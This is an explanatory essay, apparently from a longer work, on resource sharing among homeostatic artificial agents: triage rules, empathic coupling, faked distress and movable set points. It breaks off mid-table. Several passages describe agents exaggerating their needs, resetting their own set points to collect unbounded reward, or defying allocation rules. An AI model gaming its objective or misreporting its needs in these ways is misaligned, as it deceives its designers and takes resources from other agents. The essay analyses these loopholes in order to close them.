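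For example, if three agents with set points of 10, 10 and 4 share 20 units, they get 8, 8 and 4. If the first reports a set point of 20, it still gets 8. If the third reports 10, it gets 6.67, which is more than it wants. An agent that always wanted more would gain from that lie, so this guarantee of honesty depends on the agents being satiable.

It also depends on every step towards the set point being an improvement, but for an agent that cares only about survival, 4 units are no better than none. With three agents and 14 units, the equal awards rule again splits the supply equally, so all three fail under the rule that keeps satiable agents honest.

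Queuing, which Sprumont mentions as another rule that doesn't reward lies, can avoid this problem. Agents at the front do better, but drawing lots for places gives everyone the same chance. The allocator can then give each agent in turn its survival minimum of 5, stop when it can't cover another, and split what is left among those it has served. The three agents receive 7, 7 and 0.

The allocator needs to know the survival minimums. If an agent near the front overstates its minimum as 7, it gets 7 units in the first round and one of the 2 left over, for a total of 8, while the other survivor gets 6. As with the charging dock, it is safer to measure the minimums than to ask the agents for them. Even a third party may misreport. Persad and colleagues note that some transplant centres misrepresented patients' health, or temporarily altered it, because sicker patients got organs sooner.

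### Who decides, and why losers might comply

A central allocator, such as the controller of a charging dock, can measure batteries, draw lots and refuse power to the loser. But its decisions are only as good as its objective. In the calculation with three agents, changing K from 20 to 10 would mean that a second agent did not survive, and the agents might never learn why. Persad and colleagues argue that people must be able to understand an allocation system, discuss it and revise it. They also criticise hidden rationing, as when doctors kept old or very ill patients off transplant lists that were supposedly first come, first served.

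A rule is easier to agree on before anyone knows who will lose. If the three agents want to survive, each should prefer a lottery that gives it a two-thirds chance of surviving to an equal split that gives it none. If they minimise their expected squared drive, however, they will prefer the equal split, because it leaves each with a drive of 28.4 for certain, while the lottery gives an average of 39.3. They would then vote unanimously in advance for a division that none of them survives. The designer has to correct the drive before asking them to agree, for example by adding the fixed penalty for failure.

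When the agents choose a rule also matters, because an agent that already knows it is the fastest will prefer first come, first served, and one with a full battery may see no need for any rule.

If the agents decide for themselves after the shortage begins, two of them can agree to take 7 units each and leave the third with nothing. But the third can offer one of the pair 8 units and keep 6. The agent that loses its partner can then make a better offer. Since a rival offer can break up any division, the agents may still be bargaining when their batteries run out, or one may take 10 units while the others talk.

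Even under a fair rule, an agent that loses the draw has little reason to comply. The two-thirds chance was a reason to agree beforehand, but now the agent knows it will fail. If it has nothing to lose, it may fight at any odds, which is the desperado effect again. People sometimes accept a loss because they think the procedure was fair, and a designer can build agents that do the same. This is harder when the agents come from different developers, since each developer gains if its agent breaks the rule while the others keep it. The developers would need an agreement and some way to enforce it.

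A more dependable approach, as with robots that share a dock, is to give the agent that loses out a reason to wait, such as a good chance of restarting when supplies recover. If a shutdown does no lasting harm, the three agents can also take turns, each running for two days on 7 units a day and shutting down on the third.

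## Agents that feel one another's deficits

An agent that already holds the food has no reason of its own to follow a triage rule. Coupling can give it one. A designer couples an agent to its partner by adding the partner's drive to the agent's own:

D = own drive + w × partner's drive

The weight w determines how much the partner's need counts. At w = 0 the agent ignores it, and at w = 1 it counts as much as the agent's own need.

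Suppose an agent has 10 units and its partner has 4. The partner's drive is 36. The agent "feels" this deficit only in the sense that its own drive includes the partner's drive multiplied by w, so with w = 0.5 it has a drive of 18 although it is full. If it gives its partner one unit, its own part of the sum rises from 0 to 1, the partner's drive falls to 25, and the agent's total drive falls to 13.5.

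Observing a partner's deficit differs from feeling it. An agent can know that its partner has only 4 units without that number entering its own drive. In that case it will use the knowledge only for its own ends, such as picking the weaker opponent in a fight over food. Psychologists similarly distinguish cognitive empathy (working out another's state) from affective empathy (sharing it).

### Three environments, four versions

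Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the same learning agent, using w = 0.5 wherever there was coupling.

| Version | Observes the partner's state | Partner's drive counts | Learned to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | No |
| Affective | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first environment was the food-sharing task described earlier, in which the Possessor either eats each meal or passes it to a Partner that can't feed itself. If the Possessor has High energy and the Partner has Low energy, passing a meal is certain to restore the Partner and gives the Possessor a one in ten chance of dropping to Low. For a Possessor looking one step ahead, passing is worthwhile if w is above 0.1. In the affective condition, the Possessor couldn't tell when the Partner was Low, so it passed meals often and gave the Partner more than it needed. In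 the full condition, the Possessor was more likely to pass when the Partner needed food.

The second environment is a grid in which the Possessor moves along a row of five positions, with food at one end and the Partner at the other. It has to carry food to the Partner and hand it over. Each agent uses up a meal's worth of energy in about 33 steps, and a delivery takes about ten, so the Possessor has time to feed both itself and the Partner.

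In the third environment, both agents roam a two-dimensional field, where either can gather food and feed the other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move. At each step, an agent also has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that immobilises it, after which its partner has about 300 steps to bring food before the immobilised agent fails. Uncoupled agents never learned to help, even though they might later need their partner to rescue them. The agents discounted the future by 1% a step, so a rescue 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of its value. An earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), used meals three times as large in this environment and found the same pattern.

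### Inferring a partner's state

In these tests, the simulation gave the agents their partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man then replaced it with an expression, five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from the energy level. Both agents had the same network. The Possessor had access to its own energy level and expression, so it could train a decoder to estimate energy from expression. It then applied this decoder to the Partner's expression and used the estimate to calculate the Partner's drive.

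The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the grid, averaged over 20 runs.

| Version | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the Partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Observes the decoded state | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled, and observes the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupled, and observes the decoded state | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Since an agent can last about 330 steps without eating, Possessors that only observed probably fed the Partner little or nothing. Agents with coupling and a trained decoder survived up to eight times as long. The differences among the three coupled versions with trained decoders are within the margins of error.

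Coupling helped even with an untrained decoder, which Yoshida and Man did not expect. A random decoder's output still changes with the Partner's energy, so in some runs the Possessor may have fed the Partner by luck while reducing a deficit it had misread. Results with untrained decoders varied widely from run to run, which fits this explanation.

The method depends on both agents being alike. Suppose an agent with 14 units and w = 0.5 has a partner whose set point is 16 and whose survival minimum is 8. If the agent assumes that the partner's set point is 10, like its own, it keeps 8 units and passes 6, and the partner fails. If it used the correct figure, it would keep 6 and pass 8, and both would survive.

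In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tested a similar mismatch. Their agents judged how others were doing with a model of their own reward. In one game, five agents ate apples that grew only if somebody cleaned a river, and cleaning earned no reward. When two of the five valued apples twice as much as the rest, the group still cooperated, but those two ate about as many apples as the others. The same thing happened when agents could see everyone's true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show what harm comes from misjudging them.

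### From a bottleneck towards a shortage

None of these experiments tests coupling when food is scarce. In the food-sharing task, the Possessor controls access to about five times as much food as the two agents need. The experiments show that coupling can lead an agent that controls the food to share it. But with that surplus, an affective Possessor could also pass meals the Partner didn't need without leaving either agent short, which would waste food in a shortage.

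Sanyal's *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) comes closer to a shortage because there is only one item of food. The Possessor starts with an energy level of 0.55 and the Partner with 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Possessor eats the food if w is below about 0.91 and otherwise passes it. Passing the food leaves the Possessor with 0.54 instead of 0.79 and the Partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. Observation alone changed nothing, but Sanyal acknowledges that the design made this inevitable, because the Partner's state could affect the controller's choice only through coupling.

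The threshold is probably high because Sanyal's measure of distress grows in proportion to the deficit instead of its square. In the running example, an agent with 14 units and a proportional drive would keep 10 of them for any w below 1. With the squared drive, the tenth unit is worth little to a nearly full agent and much more to a hungry partner, so even a small w leads to some sharing.

Sanyal also tested a corridor in which the Possessor had 18 steps to fetch and deliver food. When the agents used little energy, the Possessor helped at every tested weight from 0.25 to 1. In harsher conditions, with higher energy use and different gains from food, no tested weight saved the Partner. Coupling gives an agent a motive to help, but the agent also needs enough time and energy to do so.

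### Fourteen units, then eight

Calculations for the running example show what coupling should do in a real shortage, but they are not experimental findings. One agent, the holder, controls the whole supply and chooses the split that minimises its coupled drive. It gives its partner units until its own deficit is w times its partner's. If its deficit is already at least that large before it gives any away, it keeps everything.

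| w | Split of 14 units (holder, partner) | Split of 8 units (holder, partner) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 4 | 8, 0 |
| 0.2 | 9, 5 | 8, 0 |
| 0.5 | 8, 6 | 6, 2 |
| 1 | 7, 7 | 4, 4 |

With 14 units, both agents survive once w reaches 0.2, so a little concern is enough. With 8 units, more concern can kill the holder without saving its partner. The holder drops below its survival minimum of 5 when w exceeds about 0.71, but the partner doesn't reach 5 until w is 1.4, so both die when w is between these values.

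The next table shows how each weight performs at different levels of supply.

| w | Both survive | Only the holder survives | Neither survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 units or more | 5 to 15 | Below 5 |
| 0.2 | 14 or more | 5 to 14 | Below 5 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 or more | 5 to 12.5 | Below 5 |
| 1 | 10 or more | Never | Below 10 |

Full concern for other agents' deficits is the best setting in every ordinary shortage but the worst in a severe one. Coupling can't replace a triage rule because the squared drive ignores any agent's survival minimum.

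Coupling does reduce the shortfall that agents compete over. Two uncoupled agents that share 14 units want 10 each, so their combined demand exceeds supply by 6. With w = 0.5 they want 8 each, and the excess falls to 2. With w = 1 they want 7 each, which the supply covers exactly.

A designer must also decide what a failed partner adds to the sum. If the partner's drive drops out, the holder can lower its coupled drive by letting the partner fail. With 8 units, a holder with w = 0.5 has a coupled drive of 48 if it keeps 6 and gives away 2, but a drive of 4 if it keeps all 8 and the failed partner no longer counts. This problem can't arise in Yoshida and Man's experiments, because a run ends as soon as either agent fails.

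### Faked distress

A coupled agent responds to the need it perceives, which gives its partner a reason to exaggerate. If the holder has 14 units and w = 0.5, an honest partner gets 6. A partner that acts as if its set point were 22 gets the 10 it really wants. At w = 1, pretending to a set point of 16 is enough. Once it gets 10 units, a satiable partner gains nothing by exaggerating further, but in both cases the holder keeps only 4 and fails.

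Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't fake their expressions, because a fixed network produced them. Sanyal fed the Possessor an incorrect signal of the Partner's energy, and the Possessor stopped helping, so a false signal can also prevent help that the partner needs.

More evidence comes from birds, whose chicks beg for food. According to *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs*, begging that does a chick too little harm can escalate until the signal becomes unreliable, and most models keep it honest by making stronger begging more harmful to the chick. Recent theory puts less emphasis on the harm that honest chicks suffer, as *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* explains. Asking for more electricity does a program almost no harm, so it can easily inflate its requests.

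Cuckoo chicks are a classic example of exaggerated begging. They are unrelated to the birds that raise them, and a single chick's calls can stimulate reed warblers as much as a whole brood of their own. But exaggerated begging doesn't work on every host. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played cuckoo calls at the nests of barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use. Males brought food less often than when they heard swallow chicks or no recording. Females did so only when the calls came from cuckoos raised by warblers. An exaggerated signal may work only if it suits its receiver.

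Bird parents also rely less on begging when food is scarce. *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* (Caro, Griffin and colleagues, 2016) compared 143 species. In good conditions, parents tended to feed the chicks that begged most. In poor conditions, they responded less to begging and more to size or mouth colour, which favours the chicks most likely to survive. Hoopoe mothers sometimes push food into the beaks of large, silent chicks while smaller ones beg. Caro and colleagues note that begging may also become less informative in a shortage because every chick is hungry. The fully coupled holder with 8 units spends food on a partner it can't save, which these parents avoid whichever explanation is right.

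For machines, the simplest protection is again to measure the battery instead of trusting the display. A designer could also cap the deficit that a holder will respond to. If the holder never assumes a set point above 10, a partner can't get more than 6 of the 14 units by exaggerating its need.

### One-sided concern

Suppose two agents take turns controlling a supply of 14 units a day, and neither can store any. The table shows an agent's own average drive over two days, without the coupled part.

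| | Partner has w = 0.5 | Partner has w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has w = 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Agent has w = 0 | 8 | 18 |

An agent's own drive is lower if it doesn't care about its partner, whether or not the partner cares, but two caring agents do better than two uncaring ones. If only one agent cares, it leaves its partner 6 units on its own day but gets 4 on the partner's day and fails, which the averages don't show. A developer who selects agents by how well each meets its own needs would therefore tend to remove coupling.

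*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) simulates a dilemma of this kind, a repeated game in which each agent scores more by defecting but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents weren't satiable. When two agents each gave 60% of the weight to their partner's score and 40% to their own, equivalent to w = 1.5, both cooperated in 95% of rounds. Against a partner that weighted only its own score, such an agent kept cooperating while the partner defected, and it ended about 5 points a round behind. It could learn to predict the defections, but its weight on the partner's score was fixed, so it could not respond by withdrawing its help. Agents that predicted their partners' actions but gave no weight to their scores did not cooperate with each other, which agrees with the results on observation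 without coupling.

One remedy is to make the weight depend on how the partner behaves. The holder could use w = 0.5 with a partner that shared yesterday and a lower weight with one that didn't. The holder would have to account for how much the partner had to share, or it might punish a partner for having little. Another remedy is to give every agent the same weight. In Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional environment, both agents used the same trained network, so they gave each other's deficits equal weight, but agents from different developers might not.

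### Favouring one's own group

An agent's weights can also differ by partner. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems (2025)* presents a method for estimating how much agents care about each other, with weights from −1 (hostile) to 1. The method assumes that an agent cares equally about everyone it meets. An agent that favours others from the same developer, for example, would violate this assumption.

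Such favouritism can be deadly even if it only adds concern. Suppose a holder divides 18 units among itself and two other agents in an ordinary shortage. If it gives both of them a weight of 0.5, it keeps 7.6 units and each of them gets 5.2, so all three survive. If it raises the weight for one of them to 1, it keeps 7 units, gives its favourite 7 and leaves 4 for the outsider, which fails. The outsider's weight is still 0.5, and the holder's total concern for the other two agents has risen.

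Caring equally about every agent doesn't protect the worst-off one either, if the concern is only for the average. In the apple game, the most productive agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained each valued the others' average reward. They harvested 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Each apple was worth the same to whichever agent ate it, so the average didn't depend on how the apples were divided. Agents that disliked inequality divided both apples and cleaning almost equally and harvested about 12% less. The squared drive should also help the worst off, since it gives extra weight to large deficits. But Yoshida and Man tested coupling only in pairs, and so did Sanyal, so their experiments couldn't show how a coupled agent treats an outsider.

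## Set points that move with conditions

In the running example, every agent has a set point of 10 units a day, however little there is. A coupled agent may give up part of its share, but its set point stays the same. In animals, set points can change with conditions. An animal with an infection defends a higher temperature than a healthy one, and some species fatten before they migrate. A set point that moves can shrink or enlarge a shortage, depending on which way it moves and when.

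### Stability through change

In 1988 the biologists Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer coined the word allostasis for regulation that changes set points in advance, according to predicted needs and conditions. They contrasted it with homeostasis, which they took to mean correcting departures from a fixed target after they occur. In a chapter of Schulkin's *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation* (2004), Sterling illustrates allostasis with one healthy adult's blood pressure over 24 hours. It varied around 110/70 for two hours, fell to 80/50 when the person dozed off in a lecture, jumped to 150/70 at a pinprick, and stayed as low as 55/30 for an hour at night. Sterling thinks the brain was matching the pressure to the demand it expected. If 110/70 were a fixed target, much of the day would count as error.

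A level can also change without the set point moving. Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, describe the physiologist Gordon's way of telling the difference. The body sweats in a hot room to resist a rise in temperature, but it shivers at the start of a fever to raise its temperature, because the set point has gone up. In the running example, an agent that has 8 units and keeps looking for more still has a set point of 10. If it stops looking at 8, its set point has probably moved.

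Gordon's test does not distinguish allostasis from drift, in which damage or habit shifts the target. An agent whose worn sensor reads 12 units as 10 will defend 12 permanently. An agent so used to 12 units that 10 no longer satisfies it will also defend 12. In allostasis, the set point follows a prediction and moves back when the prediction changes. The distinction isn't sharp, though. In *Allostasis* (2012), Sterling attributes most high blood pressure to a brain that constantly expects to need it, a prediction that has stopped updating. According to *Psychic Life-Biological Molecule Bidirectional Relationship*, the body's adjustments to repeated stress become less elastic and only partly reversible, so allostasis can end as damage.

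Physiologists disagree about whether allostasis is distinct from homeostasis. Sterling wants it to replace homeostasis. Critics answer that homeostasis never required a fixed target. Walter Cannon, who named homeostasis in the 1920s, chose the prefix *homeo-* (similar) over *homo-* (same) to allow for variation, and Ramsay and Woods point out that researchers were modelling body temperature with adjustable set points 25 years before Sterling and Eyer's paper. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, likewise regard feedback around a set point as a narrow reading of homeostasis and trace that reading to cybernetics. Some researchers keep both terms, including Ramsay and Woods, who give each a role, and Burggren and Wang (2026), who hold in *Beyond canonical homeostasis* that allostasis expands the older concept.

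Sterling and Eyer combined two features that someone building an agent can treat separately, anticipation and a movable set point. Cold skin makes the body produce heat before its core has cooled, which is anticipation with an unchanged set point. A robot that recharges before a power cut so as not to fall below 10 units does the same. Moving its set point to 12 or 8 would add the second feature.

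### Spend less or store more

Animals respond to scarcity in two opposite ways, one of which is to need less. In torpor, a small mammal or bird lets its body cool and its metabolism slow for hours or, in hibernation, for days or weeks at a time. *Daily torpor in summer- and winter-acclimated hamsters* and *The Torpid State* give somewhat different figures, partly because the second reports average minimums.

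| State | Energy use as a share of the normal resting rate |
|---|---|
| Daily torpor | About 30% in *Daily torpor in summer- and winter-acclimated hamsters*, 19% in *The Torpid State* |
| Hibernation | About 5% and 4% |

Torpor includes a drop in target body temperature. Ambler, Pickering and Swoap (2026), in *Hot take on a cool topic*, argue that underfed mice in cool surroundings save energy by cutting back on a few things that use a lot of it. The mice stop moving, their hearts do less work, and they produce much less heat because they defend a lower minimum body temperature.

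People slow down far less. Redman, Heilbronn and colleagues (2009), in *Metabolic and Behavioral Compensations in Response to Caloric Restriction*, put overweight volunteers on different diets. After three months, those who ate 25% fewer calories were using 454 kilocalories a day less than before, and those who ate 890 kilocalories a day were using 633 less. Some of this drop doesn't require a changed target, since a lighter body uses less energy. Researchers often estimate the extra slowing at rest to be 10–15%, but the *International Society of Sports Nutrition position stand* warns that this may be a significant overestimate.

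Torpor could be an alternative to the harshest kind of triage. If one of the three agents sharing 14 units could go dormant and get by on 30% of its survival minimum, it would need 1.5 units, and the other two could have 6.25 each. All three would last the day, and they could take turns being dormant. This works only if the dormant agent's actual needs fall, not just its set point.

Small birds often build up reserves when food is unpredictable. *Exposure to food insecurity increases energy storage and reduces somatic maintenance* (Andrews, Zuidersma and colleagues, 2021) reports on a 19-week study of 69 young starlings. Half always had food, while the others lost access to it for five hours a day, at unpredictable times, on five days a week. By the end, the birds with unpredictable food were 2.08 grams heavier, a difference of nearly 3% of their body weight. They also scored 3.59 for fat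 on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 3.06 for the other birds. The weight difference fluctuated and was close to zero in weeks 5 and 8, so the fat scores are the stronger evidence.

The heavier birds did not seem to eat more. They averaged 10.0 grams of food a day, compared with 10.5 for the others, although Andrews and colleagues weighed the food on only four days a week. Another starling study reports its main finding in its title, *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption*. The birds apparently built up their reserves by using less energy for other things, including maintaining their own bodies.

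Whether an animal saves or stores may depend on how much warning it gets. In *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*, Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025) took food away from 16 starlings for five hours on half of the days. For eight of the birds, the inside of the food bowl turned green an hour beforehand. The other eight saw green just as often, but it didn't predict when the food would be taken away.

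Parker and colleagues expected the warned birds to fill up during that hour. Instead, the birds ate less, and then lost less weight while the food was gone. Both groups gained weight over the 32 days, but the unwarned birds were heavier. The researchers infer that the warned birds had learned to slow their metabolism in advance, so they relied less on fat. The researchers did not measure metabolism directly, and each group had only eight birds. Still, the result makes sense, because an agent that knows when a shortage is coming can prepare for it instead of carrying reserves all the time.

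### A simulated stress signal

Simulations have moved the set point in both directions too. In *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, Khan and Lowe (2024) built an agent with two needs, energy and company. Both levels run from 0 to 1 and fall by 0.03 at each step, and the agent dies if its energy reaches 0. At each step it can eat, play or explore. Food is available in about one step in five, and a meal adds 0.4 to its energy. The agent notices hunger only when its energy is below the set point, which starts at 0.7.

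In two of the four versions, a signal modelled on the stress hormone cortisol moves that set point. The signal grows when the agent's observations are unexpected and when it rates no action clearly above the others. Two versions also learn how their actions affect their own state. Khan and Lowe ran each version ten times, for up to 300 steps.

| Version | Share of the run survived | Average energy set point |
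|---|---|---|
| Fixed set point | 41% | 0.70 |
| Fixed set point, with learning | 68% | 0.70 |
| Moving set point | 89% | 0.81 |
| Moving set point, with learning | 96% | 0.76 |

Stress raised the set point. The formula printed in the paper would lower it when the signal rises, but the results show an increase and Khan and Lowe describe one, so the formula is probably misprinted. A higher set point makes the agent hungry sooner. With a set point of 0.7, it has about 23 steps between the first sign of hunger and death, and with 0.81 it has 27.

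The fixed agent was a weak baseline. It needed about one meal every 13 steps, and exploring always produced food at the next step, so two well-chosen steps out of every 13 would have kept it fed. Without learning, it never explored and spent 87% of its actions on play. Among the learning agents, which did explore, the one with a moving set point still did better, but its stress signal also changed how fast it learned. Khan and Lowe did not test an agent with its set point fixed at 0.81. Such an agent might have done just as well, which would mean the benefit came from a higher set point rather than a moving one.

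### Six agents in three worlds

In Khan's *[Social] Allostasis* (2025), stress has the opposite effect. Six simulated animals share a field and need food and each other's company. Their stress signal rises when their needs go unmet and they see little food. The energy set point has a base of 0.7. It falls as stress rises, to 0.5 at the lowest, and rises as stress falls, to 1.0 at most. When stress is steady, it drifts slowly back to 0.7.

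Khan compared three types of agent. Fixed agents keep their set points. Allostatic agents move the energy set point as just described. Socially allostatic agents do the same and have a signal, modelled on the hormone oxytocin, that grows when they groom each other. This signal makes differences in rank matter less to them and raises the level of stress at which they may turn aggressive. Each run had six agents of the same type. Khan ran each combination of agent type and world 24 times, for 30,000 steps each time.

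| World | Food sources | Variety in allostatic agents' set point | Variety in socially allostatic agents' set point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Always four | 3.64 bits | 3.68 bits |
| Seasonal | From four to one and back, one at a time | 3.57 bits | 3.86 bits |
| Extreme | Sudden switches between four and one | 2.83 bits | 3.82 bits |

More bits mean that the set point took a greater variety of values. Fixed and allostatic agents lived about equally long in the static world, and the differences between the types widened as food became more variable. Over all three worlds, Khan reports these gains in length of life:

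| Comparison | Average gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Allostatic over fixed | 13.15% | 0.3% to 25.95% |
| Socially allostatic over allostatic | 19.20% | 7.49% to 30.89% |
| Socially allostatic over fixed | 29.31% | 18.32% to 40.3% |

Each average is in the middle of its range, so the ranges are probably margins of error rather than results for separate worlds. If so, moving the energy set point alone may have helped a lot or hardly at all. The clearer gain came from the social signal, which doesn't act on the energy set point.

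The reason moving the set point helped is also uncertain. The rule that lowers the set point in harsh conditions also lets agents fill up to 1.0 when conditions improve, so they may have lived longer because they stored more in good times. Khan attributes the benefit to agents making do with less in a harsh world, but a lower set point doesn't reduce the energy these agents use. The low variety in the extreme world could mean that the allostatic agents had found a stable setting, as Khan infers, or that their set point was stuck at its floor of 0.5.

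These models grew out of work in which the energy target was fixed. In *Modelling Adaptation through Social Allostasis*, Khan and Cañamero (2018) put six agents in worlds with 18 food items, with 6, and with 6 that were half as nutritious. Agents without the simulated hormone survived for 100%, 66–69% and 42–43% of the run, respectively. The hormone changed how much attention the agents paid to each other and how satisfying they found touch. With 6 normal items, a version of the hormone that reduced attention to others shortened survival to 57% of the run when touch was not very satisfying, but did not shorten it when touch was more satisfying. Khan and Cañamero concluded that such a hormonal signal has to adapt to its context.

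### When everyone raises the target

Khan and Lowe's simulation had only one agent, so a higher set point left no other agent with less. Suppose instead that two agents share 14 units and each raises its set point from 10 to 12, perhaps because it expects conditions to worsen.

| | Set points of 10 | Set points of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined demand | 20 | 24 |
| Gap between demand and supply | 6 | 10 |
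| Each agent's drive with 7 units | 9 | 25 |
| Gain from taking one unit from the other | 5 | 9 |
| Most that one agent would take | 3 | 5 |

The food supply is unchanged, but each agent's incentive to take food from the other has nearly doubled. A penalty of 6 points per unit would have prevented all taking at the old set points, but it doesn't at the new ones. An agent that takes all it wants now leaves the other with 2 units instead of 4.

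Yet an agent can gain by raising its set point alone. If a controller divides the 14 units to minimise total drive, and only one agent raises its set point to 12, that agent gets 8 units and the other gets 6. Once the other does the same, each gets 7 units again, but with a larger deficit than before.

A stress signal can drive this process without any rivalry. Suppose each agent sets its target at 10 plus half of its current deficit. With 7 units, its deficit is 3, so the target moves to 11.5. That makes the deficit 4.5 and moves the target to 12.25, and so on until it settles at 13, with a deficit twice as large as at the start. If each agent subtracts half of its deficit instead, its target settles at 9 and the deficit shrinks to 2. (An agent that lowers its target while others don't may simply leave them more.)

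Raising set points does little harm if agents do it early enough. If two agents have 24 units a day and expect the supply to drop to 14, each can raise its set point from 10 to 12 while there are 4 units to spare. After five days, each will have stored 10 units, enough to cover its shortfall of 3 units a day for the first three days of the shortage. The set points should return to 10 or lower when the shortage begins, because keeping them at 12 would make it worse. Agents might also limit the damage by building reserves without consuming more, as the starlings did. If warnings reduce the need for reserves, as in Parker and colleagues' experiment, a charging dock could announce its power cuts in advance.

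### Lowering the target instead of eating

An agent that can move its own set point can earn reward without finding any resources. With 6 units and a set point of 10, it earns 16 points under Keramati and Gutkin's rule if it finds 4 more units. It earns the same 16 points if it lowers the set point to 6. Most of Metoyer's agents failed to learn their task once they had an action that reset their needs, which suggests that agents do use such shortcuts.

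A designer might measure both drives in each reward against the same set point, so that moving the set point earns nothing by itself. This opens a worse loophole. The agent can raise its set point to 20 just before a meal that takes it from 6 units to 7. Its drive falls from 196 to 169, which earns 27 points. It then lowers the set point to 10 and uses up the unit, which loses 7 points. The agent is back at 6 units with a net gain of 20 points, and it can repeat this forever, so its total reward has no ceiling. With a fixed set point, the gain and the loss would cancel.

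The agents in Khan and Lowe's model could not cheat in either way, because they could only eat, play or explore, and a separate formula moved their set points. But a researcher can make the same mistake when scoring the results. Khan measures stability as the distance between an agent's levels and its set points, including the ones that have moved. An allostatic agent can therefore score better because its set point fell toward its current level. Measuring how long the agent lives avoids this flaw, as would measuring the distance from the original set point.

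Even an honest adjustment can go too far. If the set point drops to 4 while the survival minimum stays at 5, an agent with 4 units has a drive of zero and fails without looking for more. Khan's floor of 0.5 guards against this. The model depends on it heavily, because a quick rise of only 0.1 in the stress signal, which can go up to 1, can push the set point from 0.7 to the floor. In the running example, the floor should be somewhat above 5, so that an agent resting at its target can survive a small loss. The floor can safely be lower only if the agent has first cut its actual needs, as a torpid mouse does.

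Adjustment also strains the body. In 1993 McEwen and Stellar introduced the term allostatic load for the burden on a body that keeps a variable away from its earlier level for a long time. Sterling and Eyer had presented allostasis as the efficient way to regulate a body, but Ramsay and Woods note that many later writers associate it with illness. The starlings with unpredictable food regrew a plucked tail feather more slowly. Their telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, shortened by an average of 209 base pairs, compared with 77 in the other birds, though the figure of 77 has a wide margin of error.

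Neither Khan's model nor Khan and Lowe's includes a penalty for moving the agent's set point, so both may overstate the benefit. Khan and Lowe do prefer the version that survived 89% of the run to the one that survived 96%, because its average stress level was lower and prolonged stress harms real animals. For a machine, the burden could be the energy it uses to switch between modes. If each change took half a unit, two agents that each made six changes a day would use 6 units, as much as the whole gap in the 14-unit shortage. A designer can reduce this energy use by letting the set point move only when the forecast has changed by more than a minimum amount.

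### Where the adjuster should sit

Khan and Cañamero's later paper, *The Long-Term Efficacy of “Social Buffering” in Artificial Social Agents* (2022), calls allostasis a "second-order" mechanism because it adapts the regulating mechanism itself. This suggests that the part of an agent that learns from reward should be able to read the agent's set point but not change it. A separate adjuster should move the set point within fixed limits and bring it back when conditions return to normal.

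The adjuster also needs information that the learner can't manipulate. In Khan's model, stress depends partly on how much food an agent can see. Those agents don't learn, but a learning agent could discover that facing an empty corner raises its stress, which lowers its target and so relieves its hunger. A direct measurement of the supply would be harder for the agent to manipulate.

When agents share a supply, one adjuster at the supply should probably set all their targets. A charging dock with 14 units for two robots can set both targets at 7, whereas two separate adjusters might each respond to the same forecast of a shortage by setting a target of 12. The drawback is that one wrong forecast then distorts every robot's target, so the dock shouldn't be able to set a target below a robot's survival minimum.

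Sterling gives the brain a similar role, predicting needs and sharing out resources among the other organs. But even bodies may have more than one controller. Ramsay and Woods describe an experiment in which researchers warmed one part of an animal's nervous system while cooling another, and its body responded by warming and cooling itself at the same time. Robots also differ from organs because one robot can outlive another, whereas a heart and a liver die together, so neither gains by taking more blood than it needs. If the robots have different owners, each owner would also have to accept a target that somebody else sets.

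## Lowering set points together

A charging dock that has 14 units for two robots and sets both targets at 7 is following a simple rule. It multiplies every set point by the same factor:

new set point = original set point × supply / total need

Here the factor is 14/20, or 0.7. An agent that gets 7 units now has a drive of zero. At the old set point, taking a unit from the other agent was worth 5 points. Now it is worth nothing, and it raises the taker's drive if excess counts as well as deficit. The factor should never go above 1, or a supply of 24 units would raise both set points to 12.

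With three agents, the factor is 14/30 and each aims for 4.67 units. All three reach their targets exactly but still fail. The rule therefore works only in less severe shortages. In a severe one, the dock first has to choose which agents will run (triage). Here, it can choose two and then apply the rule to them.

Even in an ordinary shortage, lowering set points together can leave an agent with too little to survive if the agents' minimums differ. Suppose one of the two agents needs 8 units to survive instead of 5. The supply of 14 still covers both minimums, but a target of 7 is too low for that agent. A safer version gives each agent its minimum and scales down only the part of its set point above that. Both agents then survive, with about 5.7 and 8.3 units.

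The rule also rewards exaggeration, as proportional division does. If one agent falsely reports a set point of 20, the factor falls to 0.47, so that agent gets 9.3 units while the honest agent gets 4.7 and fails.

### The temptation to keep the old target

Without a dock to set the targets, each agent or its owner has to decide whether to lower the agent's target. If one agent lowers its target to 7 and the other keeps 10, the agent that kept 10 can reach the 14 available units first, take 10 and leave 4. If the agent with the lower target gets there first, it takes 7 and leaves 7.

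The table shows an agent's average drive if each agent is equally likely to arrive first. Drives are measured against the original set point of 10 because that is the agent's goal when it makes the choice.

| | Other agent lowers its target | Other agent keeps 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lowers its target | 9 | 22.5 |
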